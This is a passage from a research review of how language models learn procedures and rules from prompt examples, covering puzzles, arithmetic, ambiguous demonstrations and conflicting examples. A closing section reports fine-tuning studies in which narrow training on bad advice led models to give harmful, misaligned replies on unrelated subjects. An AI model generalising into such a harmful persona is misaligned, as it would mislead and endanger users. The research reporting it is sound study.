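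A common way to improve worked-example prompts is to sample several solutions and take the most frequent answer. Stechly and colleagues tried this with five solutions per problem, and GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy dropped from 40.6% to 24.5% with the narrow prompt. The model gave five different plans for most problems, so there was usually no most frequent answer.

### Coins, letters and sums

Stechly and colleagues then made longer versions of three simpler tasks and gave them to GPT-4-Turbo. In the first, a coin starts heads up, each person in a list either flips it or leaves it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. In the second, the model joins the last letters of the words in a list. In the third, it simplifies nested arithmetic expressions such as 3/(9−(5+1)), whose intermediate results are all whole numbers from 1 to 9. They tested this third task with and without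 a note stating that range.

| Prompt | Coin flips | Last letters | Sums | Sums, range stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answering | 56.4% | 10.0% | 24.1% | 45.6% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 95.7% | 52.5% | 56.1% | 42.8% |
| Worked examples | 98.9% | 51.1% | 50.4% | 69.3% |
| Worked examples with wrong steps | 96.8% | 48.2% | not tested | not tested |

The coin-flip procedure transferred well to longer problems. The examples involved at most three people, but accuracy was perfect with up to four and stayed at or above 90% until there were 31. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The model only has to count the flips and check whether the total is even.

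Accuracy on the last-letter and sum tasks was good for short problems but fell quickly as the problems grew. With long lists of words, the model still tended to write the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues took this as a sign that the examples had changed the style of the output without teaching the procedure.

However, GPT-4-Turbo did about as well on coins and letters when given the usual sentence and no examples. It already had a method for both tasks, so its failures on long lists are weak evidence about what it can learn from a demonstration. The sums with a stated range are better evidence, because worked examples raised accuracy on them by 24 points, while the sentence lowered it slightly.

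Two variants of the letter task were less familiar. In one, the model had to give the last vowel of each word, and worked examples raised accuracy from 5.8% to 27.0%. In the other, it had to give letter 1 of word 1, letter 2 of word 2 and so on, and accuracy rose from 1.8% to 26.0%. In one printed answer to the second variant, the words were "Analy" and "Daniel", so the correct answer was "aa". The model took the right two letters but kept alternating between the words until it had six. Only the sixth letter failed to match the position the model gave for it, so its main mistake was not stopping after two. The examples of one and two words showed when to stop but did not explain it.

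### Small errors over many steps

A model could also fail on long problems without misunderstanding anything. If it gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent and it never corrects a mistake, then

> chance of getting all t steps right = pᵗ

At 98% accuracy per step, 30 steps come out right about 55% of the time and 100 steps about 13% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the length at which a model succeeds half the time:

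> t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A tiny improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore look like a sudden new ability to handle long problems.

Stechly and colleagues rejected this explanation for the sums. Only 118 sums with two single-digit numbers have a single-digit result, so they could test them all. Five models, from GPT-4-Turbo down to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, answered every one correctly at various sampling settings. The researchers argued that errors can't accumulate if no single operation fails, so the models must have failed to learn the algorithm from the examples.

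The argument assumes that a step in a long solution is the same as a sum on its own. To simplify a nested expression, the model also has to find the innermost brackets, copy everything else correctly and put the result in the right place, none of which is tested by the 118 sums. Even for the arithmetic alone, solving all 118 problems correctly once would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.5% (at 95% confidence), which would leave only a 48% chance of completing 29 operations without a mistake. The repeated tests at different settings make such a high rate less likely.

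Sinha and colleagues found more direct evidence that accuracy on a single step can mislead. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when the best of them, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, answered directly, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

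The accuracy of individual steps fell as the run went on. A step counted as right if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history that contained a chosen share of mistakes. By turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone reduced it. Errors in the history reduced it further. Larger models were just as prone to this second effect, but models trained to reason were not.

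An error rate that rises with length also produces a different pattern of failure. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in a model's attention add up over the text and produce a wrong token once they cross a threshold. Their formula for accuracy on a task of length c has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model might plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

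> accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r·c²))

If r is 0.0014, the formula matches the simple one at 30 steps but behaves quite differently on either side:

| Steps | 2% error at every step | Accumulating error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 74% | 96% |
| 30 | 55% | 55% |
| 60 | 30% | 18% |

In the second pattern, the model seems to master the task and then collapse, which observers could easily mistake for the limit of its understanding. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula against the results of three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted well in nearly every case, while a constant error rate did not. This is only modest evidence for their account of the mechanism, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many gradual declines. A version in which errors accumulate differently also fitted about as well. But the fit shows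 that a sharp drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the procedure.

Rule induction is working out the rule that the examples follow, and rule execution is applying a known rule correctly. Stechly and colleagues attributed the failures on sums to induction, but their evidence is equally compatible with failures to execute the parts of each step that they did not test.

### Examples that carried further

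Some prompts from the same period transferred much better. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) gave Codex three worked examples of addition with answers of up to five digits. Its accuracy stayed high on numbers of up to 19 digits. Compared with the best earlier prompts, theirs cut errors by a factor of about nine on addition, ten on parity (whether a list of ones and zeros has an odd number of ones), five on multiplication and two on subtraction.

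The examples split each number into a list of digits, named the digits in each column, and gave the carry before and after every addition, along with the calculation that produced it. An ordinary worked example might just have "8+7=15, carry the 1", which a model could read as an instruction to carry 1 every time, much as Gemma-2 tended to add 2 in base 8 whether or not there was a carry. Showing the calculation removes this ambiguity, and listing the digits makes it easier to find the right pair to add.

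Zhou, Nova and colleagues also tested whether Codex followed the written rules or just used the layout as a cue for addition it already knew. Accuracy fell somewhat when they put errors in a few of the steps, and to almost nothing when they made the same kind of error in every step. A model that needed only a cue would have ignored the errors, as text-davinci-002 mostly did with the nonsense about Leah's chocolates. This is some of the best evidence that a model can take a procedure from a prompt, although this procedure had appeared many times in its training data.

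In least-to-most prompting, the model first breaks a problem into a series of easier ones, then solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* and tested it on SCAN, an artificial language in which "turn around right" means four right turns. One part of SCAN tests commands that need longer sequences of actions than any in its training data. A version of Codex got 99.7% of these right with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with ordinary worked examples. The prompt had 14 examples of how to translate commands, while specialised systems had trained on more than 15,000.

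Two features of the set-up made the task easier. The language is small enough for 14 examples to cover nearly all its constructions, so the model mostly had to recombine pieces it had seen. The model also wrote repeated actions in a compact notation, which software then expanded, so it never had to write the longest sequences in full.

The same paper includes the last-letter task, which allows a closer comparison with the results of Stechly and colleagues. The examples had two and three words, and the tests had up to 12:

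| Words in the list | Ordinary worked examples | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

With ordinary worked examples, the model lists all the last letters and then joins them at once. With least-to-most examples, it adds one letter at a time to the string it has already built, so the final step is no harder for twelve words than for three. Accuracy still declined as the lists got longer. If all the words were equally difficult, the least-to-most results would imply about 98.5% accuracy per word on lists of four and 97.5% on lists of twelve, compared with 95.8% and 90.9% for ordinary examples. The least-to-most procedure therefore made each step more reliable and reduced the decline with length.

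*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared prompting with fine-tuning on two tasks, parity and tracking the values of variables through a short program. Models fine-tuned on short problems did badly on longer ones, and making the models larger did not help. Prompting a large pretrained model with a few examples that included a scratchpad worked much better. This is a little surprising, since fine-tuning supplies far more examples. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on short problems rewards any shortcut that works at those lengths, while prompting leaves the model's existing abilities unchanged.

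Results on logical proofs were more mixed. Saparov, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested four language models in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples* (OOD means "out of distribution"). The problems used made-up facts, so the models had to derive the conclusions from the text. When the examples showed different deduction rules in separate proofs, the models could combine the rules in one proof, but they had trouble with proofs longer than those in the examples. They also needed explicit demonstrations to use proof by cases or proof by contradiction, both of which start by assuming something that may turn out to be false.

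### The Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

In 2025 the argument moved to reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several of them in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using four puzzles whose size they could vary. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ−1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

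Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and none could solve much larger towers. Shojaee and colleagues then added the standard solution to the prompt as pseudocode, a plain-language outline of a computer program. To move n disks, it first moves the top n−1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, and then the n−1 disks on top of it. The models still began to fail at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found this striking because following a given method should take much less work than discovering one.

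The simplest explanation is that the models already knew the method. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) point out in *LEAD* that one reply to the paper reported that the same models could write a program that solves the puzzle. If so, giving them the method again would add nothing, and the test would be a poor measure of their ability to learn a procedure from a prompt.

Shojaee and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the test on a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, where red and blue pieces in a row have to change sides by sliding and jumping. Supplying an algorithm did not help there either. But the pseudocode for this puzzle was a search procedure that tries every legal move and backs up when it gets stuck. It did not identify the right move, so the models still had to search for it. The Blocksworld examples that justified every move also had this weakness.

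The most widely discussed reply concerned output limits. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. At that rate, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, while 13 disks would need about 82,000, more than the experiments' limit of 64,000. A model that rewrote its whole list after every move would use roughly 5M² tokens for M moves, so it would exceed the limit with only seven disks, which would take about 81,000 tokens.

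This objection holds for the largest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. But it doesn't explain the failures on smaller towers. With ten disks, the first illegal move typically came about 100 moves into a solution of 1,023, long before the models could have run out of tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens and found that the models never reached it, so they were not rewriting the list at every move.

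*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the larger versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these versions too, and noted that the models were already failing on versions with three pairs of people, which take only 11 moves.

Raju and Netrapalli ran a cleaner version of the supplied-algorithm test. They gave three reasoning models a rule that identifies the disk for any move from the move's number alone. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and the first 1 from the right is in the third place, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also labelled the disks randomly so that the models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy was high for short stretches of the solution but still collapsed for long ones. The models did not have to search or keep track of a nested procedure, so slips in execution are a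 likelier cause than a failure to understand the method.

### One step at a time

If long stretches of text cause the errors, a model should do better when it sees only what it needs for the next step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each move was a separate call to a fairly small model that did not do long reasoning, and the model saw only its instructions and the current state of the puzzle.

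They also had the model answer each step repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the wrong one is

> (1−p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ)

At 98% accuracy per vote and a required lead of three votes, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about 1 in 118,000, or roughly nine errors in a million moves. With a required lead of five votes, the chance falls to about 1 in 280 million, and the whole solution would be flawless more than 99% of the time. Without voting, the same 98% accuracy gave only a 55% chance of completing 30 steps.

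The calculation depends on errors being fairly random. Pushkin and Abbé found that this holds for the Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping. They included the best strategy for each puzzle in the prompt, this time with an actual procedure for choosing moves, and asked for one move per call. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made errors at most 8% of the time on any step. In Checker Jumping, it was nearly perfect on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting can't fix those few steps, because the wrong answer wins the vote.

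Average accuracy can hide a few hard steps. Checker Jumping with 12 pieces a side takes 168 moves. A model that never fails on 166 of them and succeeds 40% of the time on each of the other two averages 99.3% accuracy per move but completes the puzzle only 16% of the time. The hard steps also differed between models, so they seem to depend more on the model than on the puzzle's difficulty.

Working out slightly more of the solution helped with those steps. When o4-mini gave conflicting answers for a move, Pushkin and Abbé had it work out the next eight moves and then vote, which let it detect when a bad move led to trouble. It could then solve puzzles with 13 pieces a side, while isolated steps had failed beyond 11. Long histories cause mistakes, but a model needs some history or lookahead to detect its mistakes.

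Small networks trained from scratch show a similar benefit. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, kept a list of pending instructions outside the network and showed it only the current one. The network learned the Tower of Hanoi procedure well enough to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, and solved more than 99% of new Blocksworld problems. In an early version of the Hanoi experiment, most failures came from arithmetic on unfamiliar numbers. These failures disappeared once the researchers handled the arithmetic separately.

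### Newer models on the same puzzles

Recent models don't need most of this help on Blocksworld. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 45 large problems with up to 477 blocks and tested models on them without tools. In the current version of the paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of them, GPT-5 solved 21 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The best conventional planner solved 29 within its 30-minute limit. Across eight kinds of planning problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 out of 360 and the best conventional planner solved 234.

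The prompts contained two solved problems, but both came from other kinds of planning, so the models had no demonstration of how to stack blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks, the universal method that Stechly and colleagues had written out for GPT-4 two years earlier. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, Gemini still solved 31 of the 45 problems. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised the renamed problems as Blocksworld, so its success was partly due to familiarity with the task.

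Long solutions are also less of a barrier. On the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps in a single turn without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. But some steps in Checker Jumping with 15 pieces a side were still hard for GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, reports that performance still breaks down as the puzzles become more complex.

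For smaller models, the prompt can still make a large difference. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) tested an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights, also at a low level of reasoning, on small block-stacking problems that required the shortest plan. With the benchmark's usual prompt, which contains the rules and one example, the model got about 5% right. Another model then read ten of its attempts and wrote a new prompt to prevent the mistakes in them. Accuracy rose to 47%, and to 58% when Claude Opus 5 wrote the prompt. GPT-4 improved by a similar amount in 2024 when given worked examples of the right method.

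### What makes a procedure carry over

The clearest difference between the successful and unsuccessful prompts is that the successful ones specify what to do next, as the universal Blocksworld method and the explicit carries in addition do. More detail doesn't help if the model still has to guess which step to take next, as it did with the examples that only proved each move legal and with the search procedure for Checker Jumping.

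The position of the information also matters. Least-to-most prompting, lists of digits and separate calls for each move all put information close to where the model uses it. Raju and Netrapalli got a similar benefit on multiplication by having the model write numbers as polynomials, which label each digit with its place. This made the procedure easier to execute, though no more correct. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one.

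The results on proof by contradiction suggest that models also combine familiar steps more readily than they produce a kind of step missing from the examples. Repeating a known step many times is a separate difficulty. The length at which models fail has risen so quickly that a failure at 20 blocks in 2024 probably reflected the models of the time more than a fixed limit on learning from examples.

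Almost all of these procedures were in the models' training data, though. Addition, Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi are textbook problems, and the strongest models now solve them with no demonstration of the method. The test in which Codex followed systematically wrong addition rules is one of the few here where the prompt conflicted with prior knowledge, and it suggests that a sufficiently explicit demonstration can override that knowledge.

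## When the examples fit more than one rule

The examples that led Codex to follow false addition rules spelled out every carry, which left little doubt about the intended rule. Most prompts are vaguer. In the running example, "1+1=3, 2+2=5", the intended rule is off-by-one addition, but other rules also fit.

### Three rules for two sums

Call the two numbers a and b. At least three simple rules produce both examples, and they disagree about 3+5:

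| Rule | 1+1 | 2+2 | 3+5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2a + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2b + 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Because a and b are equal in both examples, a solver can't tell how much each number contributes. The rule c·a + (2−c)·b + 1 fits for any value of c. Adding 3+3=7 and 4+4=9 to the prompt would not rule out any of these values, but adding 1+2=4 would leave only c = 1, because the formula gives 5−c for that example.

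A written step can also identify the rule if it shows how each number is used. The middle value alone (1+1 → 2 → 3) doesn't help here, since a+b, 2a and 2b all equal 2. Even "1+1=2, then 2+1=3" is slightly ambiguous, because the first sum could be a number added to itself. Putting the step in words, as in "Add the first number to the second, then add 1", removes the ambiguity.

A rule is identifiable if the demonstrations single it out from every rival under consideration. In symbols, if H is the set of candidate rules, then h* is identifiable when it is the only h in H for which

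> h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example i

The definition has to specify which competing rules count. "Add one to the sum, unless the first number is 3" fits every example that doesn't start with 3, and someone can always invent another exception, so no prompt rules out every alternative. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023), which tests how models continue number sequences, handles this by listing the possible rules in the prompt. It counts a sequence as unambiguous if the listed rules allow only one continuation.

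A tester with a+b+1 in mind would mark 7 as a wrong answer to 3+5. But 7 is consistent with the two examples, so the answer may show only that the model is biased toward 2a+1. An answer of 9 is also weak evidence of learning, since the model may simply be biased toward treating a plus sign as addition. If the question were 3+3, all three rules would give 7, so the answer wouldn't show which one the model had used.

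### Which rule a model prefers

Researchers can give a model examples that fit two rules equally well, then ask about a case where the rules disagree. The answer shows which rule the model follows.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave language models prompts with 16 examples that fit more than one rule. In one version, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on either sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on cases such as positive restaurant reviews, where the two features imply different labels.

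Both the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 were much more likely to use sentiment than topic, length or punctuation. On tasks that involve two texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow features like shared words, while text-davinci-002 used the meaning. On toxic comments, neither model clearly favored one feature.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature in four ways. They used meaningful label words ("short" and "long" in place of 0 and 1), added an instruction, added a one-line explanation to each example, or replaced half of the examples with ones that only the intended feature could explain. The table shows how often the models followed the intended feature, averaged over all tasks.

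| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanation in each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples replaced | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that a model can fail to identify a rule even when the examples make it identifiable. Eight of the 16 examples now contradicted the usual feature and all 16 fitted the intended one, yet text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature only about half the time.

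Explanations worked better for that model, although they were only templates such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1." The examples were as ambiguous as before, so the written reason must have made the difference. The experiments on GSM8K could hardly have revealed this use for worked steps, because the models could already identify the kind of answer required. But no method worked consistently. On the sentence task, explanations raised the use of word overlap by only 3 points and the use of text type by around 50.

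Language models can also favour some numerical rules over others. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2023 work that found that GPT-3 leans towards functions whose output rises with the input, and that demonstrations can shift this tendency.

### Simple rules and narrow rules

Models may have a more general preference for the simplest rule that fits the examples. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, looked for this preference in small transformers trained from scratch on linear functions. Half the training tasks used all 20 coefficients, and the other half used only the first ten and set the rest to zero. Either kind of function can perfectly fit 10 to 19 examples of a ten-coefficient task, but the transformers' predictions were much closer to the ten-coefficient solution.

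The Bayesian weighting of tasks explains this, because a flexible family of rules spreads its probability over many possible patterns and so gives less to any particular one. Deora and colleagues work out the penalty for sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous s symbols:

> log p(sequence | s) ≈ fit − ½ · Vˢ · (V−1) · log T

Here V is the number of different symbols and T is the length of the sequence. With three symbols and a length of 300, the penalty is about 17 if each symbol depends on one predecessor and about 154 if it depends on three. The simpler version is therefore strongly favored when both fit equally well, but if each symbol really does depend on three predecessors, the improvement in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the extra penalty.

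Networks trained only on the complex tasks had no such preference, so the preference seems to come from the mix of training tasks rather than the transformer design.

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven bits. The simple rule copied the first bit, and the complex one gave the majority value of three other bits. When the examples fitted both rules, GPT-4 mostly followed the simple one. When they fitted only the majority rule, it shifted towards that rule. Because the simple rule always used the first bit, GPT-4 may have favoured it as much for that position as for its simplicity.

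People have a related preference for narrow rules. Suppose a hidden program prints 2, 16 and 4. These are all even numbers, but they are also all powers of two, and most people would guess the latter, since it would be an odd coincidence for a program that prints any even number to pick only those. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and seven powers of two (counting 1), so three random draws favour the narrow rule by

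> (50/7)³ ≈ 364 to 1

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' answers with people's answers on 146 puzzles of this kind. With a plain prompt, the models mostly did no better than random answers. Llama-3-8B said "yes" to 85% of the candidate numbers, compared with 24% for people.

GPT-4o could name the relevant properties of numbers almost perfectly, but it hardly used them until the prompt listed them. With the list, it closely matched the human pattern. Two worked examples that named the shared property (such as "divisible by 3") had a similar effect. The list and the worked examples helped the smaller models less reliably, perhaps because those models had learned less about numbers. The GPT-4o result resembles the one with hidden fruit maps, where demonstrations got models to use information they already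 had.

### The guardian and the weapon

A fair test of rule learning should therefore use examples that identify the rule. Hero's Journey, a text game that Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) published in June, meets this condition by design. The player has to defeat a guardian and knows its class (such as ranger) and role (such as berserker). A hidden rule links these traits to the weapon that works. The prompt contains accounts of earlier adventurers who succeeded, along with four irrelevant accounts that follow no pattern. The player's guardian has a combination of traits that the relevant accounts don't include.

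In half of the eight tasks the rule determines the weapon. In the other half it changes the procedure, by adding a ritual or a potion to the usual sequence of fetching a weapon, travelling and fighting. Each half uses the same four forms of rule:

| Form | Weapon tasks | Procedure tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Class and role each add to the weapon's size | Class and role each add to the number of rituals |
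| Compositional | Class sets the size, role sets the colour | Class sets the extra action, role sets whether it comes before or after buying the weapon |
| Conditional | Class decides whether role controls size or colour | Class decides whether role controls the action or its timing |
| Override | Class sets the size, except that one role always needs the same weapon | Class sets the action and timing, except that one role always needs the same ones |

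The identifiability condition prevents the problem with 1+1 and 2+2. Suppose the accounts showed only that a ranger-prophet needs a large red weapon and a captain-chirurgeon needs a short purple one. Class and role change together, so a reader couldn't tell which controls the size. Zheng and colleagues therefore include pairs that share one trait and differ in the other, linked so that a reader can compare all the classes with one another and all the roles with one another. For an override rule, the special role has to appear with at least two classes.

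Whether the examples meet the condition necessarily depends on which forms of rule are allowed. In the additive procedure task, a player may see that three kinds of guardian need one, two and two rituals, and have to infer that the fourth needs three. But the rule "two rituals if either trait calls for it" also fits those examples, and it predicts two for the fourth.

The main measure multiplies the success rate by efficiency. If there are n possible options and the player succeeds on try t, the efficiency is

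> (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

This measure is 1 for success on the first try and 0 for success on the last. With five options, success on the second try scores 0.375. For the other measure, the model states the rule in words, and another model grades the statement. The grader agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

Zheng and colleagues tested six models on 20 versions of each task, and seven people on one version of each. The strongest model overall was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It scored 51% on efficient success and 41% on stating the rule, while people scored 64% and 71%. The table gives efficient success by task. Its guessing column shows what the formula gives for a player who tries the options in random order without repeating one or wasting a move.

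| Task | Guessing | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, additive | 32% | 65% | 85% | 63% |
| Weapon, compositional | 23% | 93% | 91% | 75% |
| Weapon, conditional | 29% | 35% | 38% | 57% |
| Weapon, override | 36% | 83% | 70% | 78% |
| Procedure, additive | 42% | 35% | 45% | 61% |
| Procedure, compositional | 36% | 12% | 3% | 57% |
| Procedure, conditional | 42% | 16% | 26% | 62% |
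| Procedure, override | 36% | 21% | 47% | 58% |

GPT-OSS-120B averaged 71% on the weapon tasks and people averaged 68%, so the model's lower overall score comes entirely from the procedure tasks. People also lost points on those and other tasks through typing errors and wrong turns, even when they understood the rule.

The compositional weapon task is good evidence of rule learning. The right weapon never appears in the accounts, so copying can't produce it, and both GPT models scored far above the guessing rate. The conditional weapon task is much weaker evidence. When Zheng and colleagues varied the number of relevant accounts, scores on most tasks rose until there were enough accounts to identify the rule, then levelled off. Scores on the conditional task peaked earlier and then fell, closely following the chance of getting the right answer by copying a weapon from the prompt.

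Replacing the names with nonsense syllables made little difference, so the models weren't relying on what they knew about rangers.

None of the four prompting methods reliably improved the procedure scores, and Zheng and colleagues leave the reason open. One of the methods, which has the model propose a rule, check it against the examples and revise it, did raise Qwen3.5-27B from 42% to 87% on the compositional weapon task.

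Part of the difficulty with procedures is probably in carrying them out. GPT-5.4-mini did 27 points better when it only had to state the right procedure than when it had to carry it out, and a better guess at the rule wouldn't fix that. But Qwen3.5-27B did 11 points worse when it only had to state the procedure, so this can't be the full explanation. The models may also never propose the right sort of rule. In a weapon task the plan stays the same and the model fills in one blank, but in a procedure task it has to notice that the plan itself changes, which it won't discover by revising a guess about weapons.

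The human figures come from a very small group. The models also had to keep each output under 512 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, so their scores may understate what they could do.

### One bad example among good ones

Real prompts can also contain mistakes, so that no simple rule fits every example. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested this with a hidden arithmetic operation. A prompt might show 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, then ask for 6 ? 3. Three of the examples fit addition, but 7 ? 2 = 5 fits subtraction.

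With one bad example in the prompt, the four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, lost an average of 16 percentage points of accuracy over this task and a similar one with invented words. The worst loss was 58 points, and accuracy still fell with seven good examples and one bad one. A sensible reader would instead treat the odd example as a slip. If each example had a 5% chance of using the wrong one of the two operations, three examples against one would favour addition by 19², or 361 to 1.

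When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B applied the bad example's operation 81% of the time. How much harm the bad example did depended on its position in the prompt, although the order of the examples carries no information about the rule.

Jiao and colleagues found traces of both operations in the models' early and middle layers, but a preference for one formed only near the final layer. They identified attention heads that reacted strongly to the bad example or shifted the final answer towards it. Disabling a few of these heads improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, whereas disabling random heads lowered it. For Qwen3-4B the improvement was never more than 2%, so these heads are only part of the explanation.

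In the study by Si and colleagues, eight contrary examples out of 16 often failed to shift a model from its preferred feature, but here a single example could mislead the models. The most likely reason is that they had no strong preference among addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a little evidence for any of them was enough to sway the models.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

A correct example can also do harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (May 2026), Qiu, Peng and colleagues edited the film reviews in a prompt to change their sentiment, and updated the labels to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", with the label "negative". They left the test reviews unchanged.

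| Model | No examples | 32 ordinary examples | 32 edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-4, 2 billion | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Every edited example has the right label, yet the accuracy of two of these models fell to not far above chance. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the reversal as part of the rule. The examples again seem to fit more than one rule. Both "report the sentiment" and "give the opposite of what the strongest word suggests" fit a set of edited reviews, but they give different answers for an ordinary review. Including ordinary reviews in the prompt would show which rule is meant. When a quarter of the examples were edited, Llama-2 still scored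 98.5%.

Disruption alone doesn't explain the drop. When Qiu and colleagues replaced all 32 texts with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", Llama-2 scored 85.6% and the smaller Llama-3.1 scored 95.1%.

Worked examples can have this effect too, though a milder one. On hard logic problems, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the eight examples and shuffled the premises, but kept the reasoning and answers correct. With these changes, the smaller Llama-3.1's score fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below the 53.0% it scored with no examples. Gemma-4 with 31 billion weights did best with no examples (87.3%), and the unaltered examples lowered its score to 85.9%.

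### Narrow examples with broad effects

Examples of wrong advice about cars fit the rule "be wrong about cars", but they also fit "give bad advice about everything" and "behave like someone who wishes people harm". If a model adopts one of the broader rules, it learns more than the topic of the examples would suggest.

The evidence here comes from fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on sets of bad answers, each set covering about 6,000 requests in one field. The models then also gave misaligned replies (harmful, or at odds with what their developers intended) to questions on other subjects. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

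*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports similar results for OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Before the extra training, a judge rated more than 95% of its replies as aligned. After the model was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its replies were misaligned. The rate was generally highest on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training examples, so some of the effect is ordinary generalisation to similar cases. But the model also gave misaligned replies to questions about its worldview and about everyday relationships.

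A prompt full of such answers would be ambiguous in the same way, but these results don't show that it would have the same effect. The fine-tuning used thousands of answers, and a few examples in a prompt may not override what the model learned before. A model might also continue a run of bad answers because it is imitating the prompt, with no broader change in behavior. An experiment could check for this by comparing harmful examples with wrong but harmless ones in the same format, and by asking about subjects far from the examples.

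## Finding an unstated rule, and whether reasoning first helps

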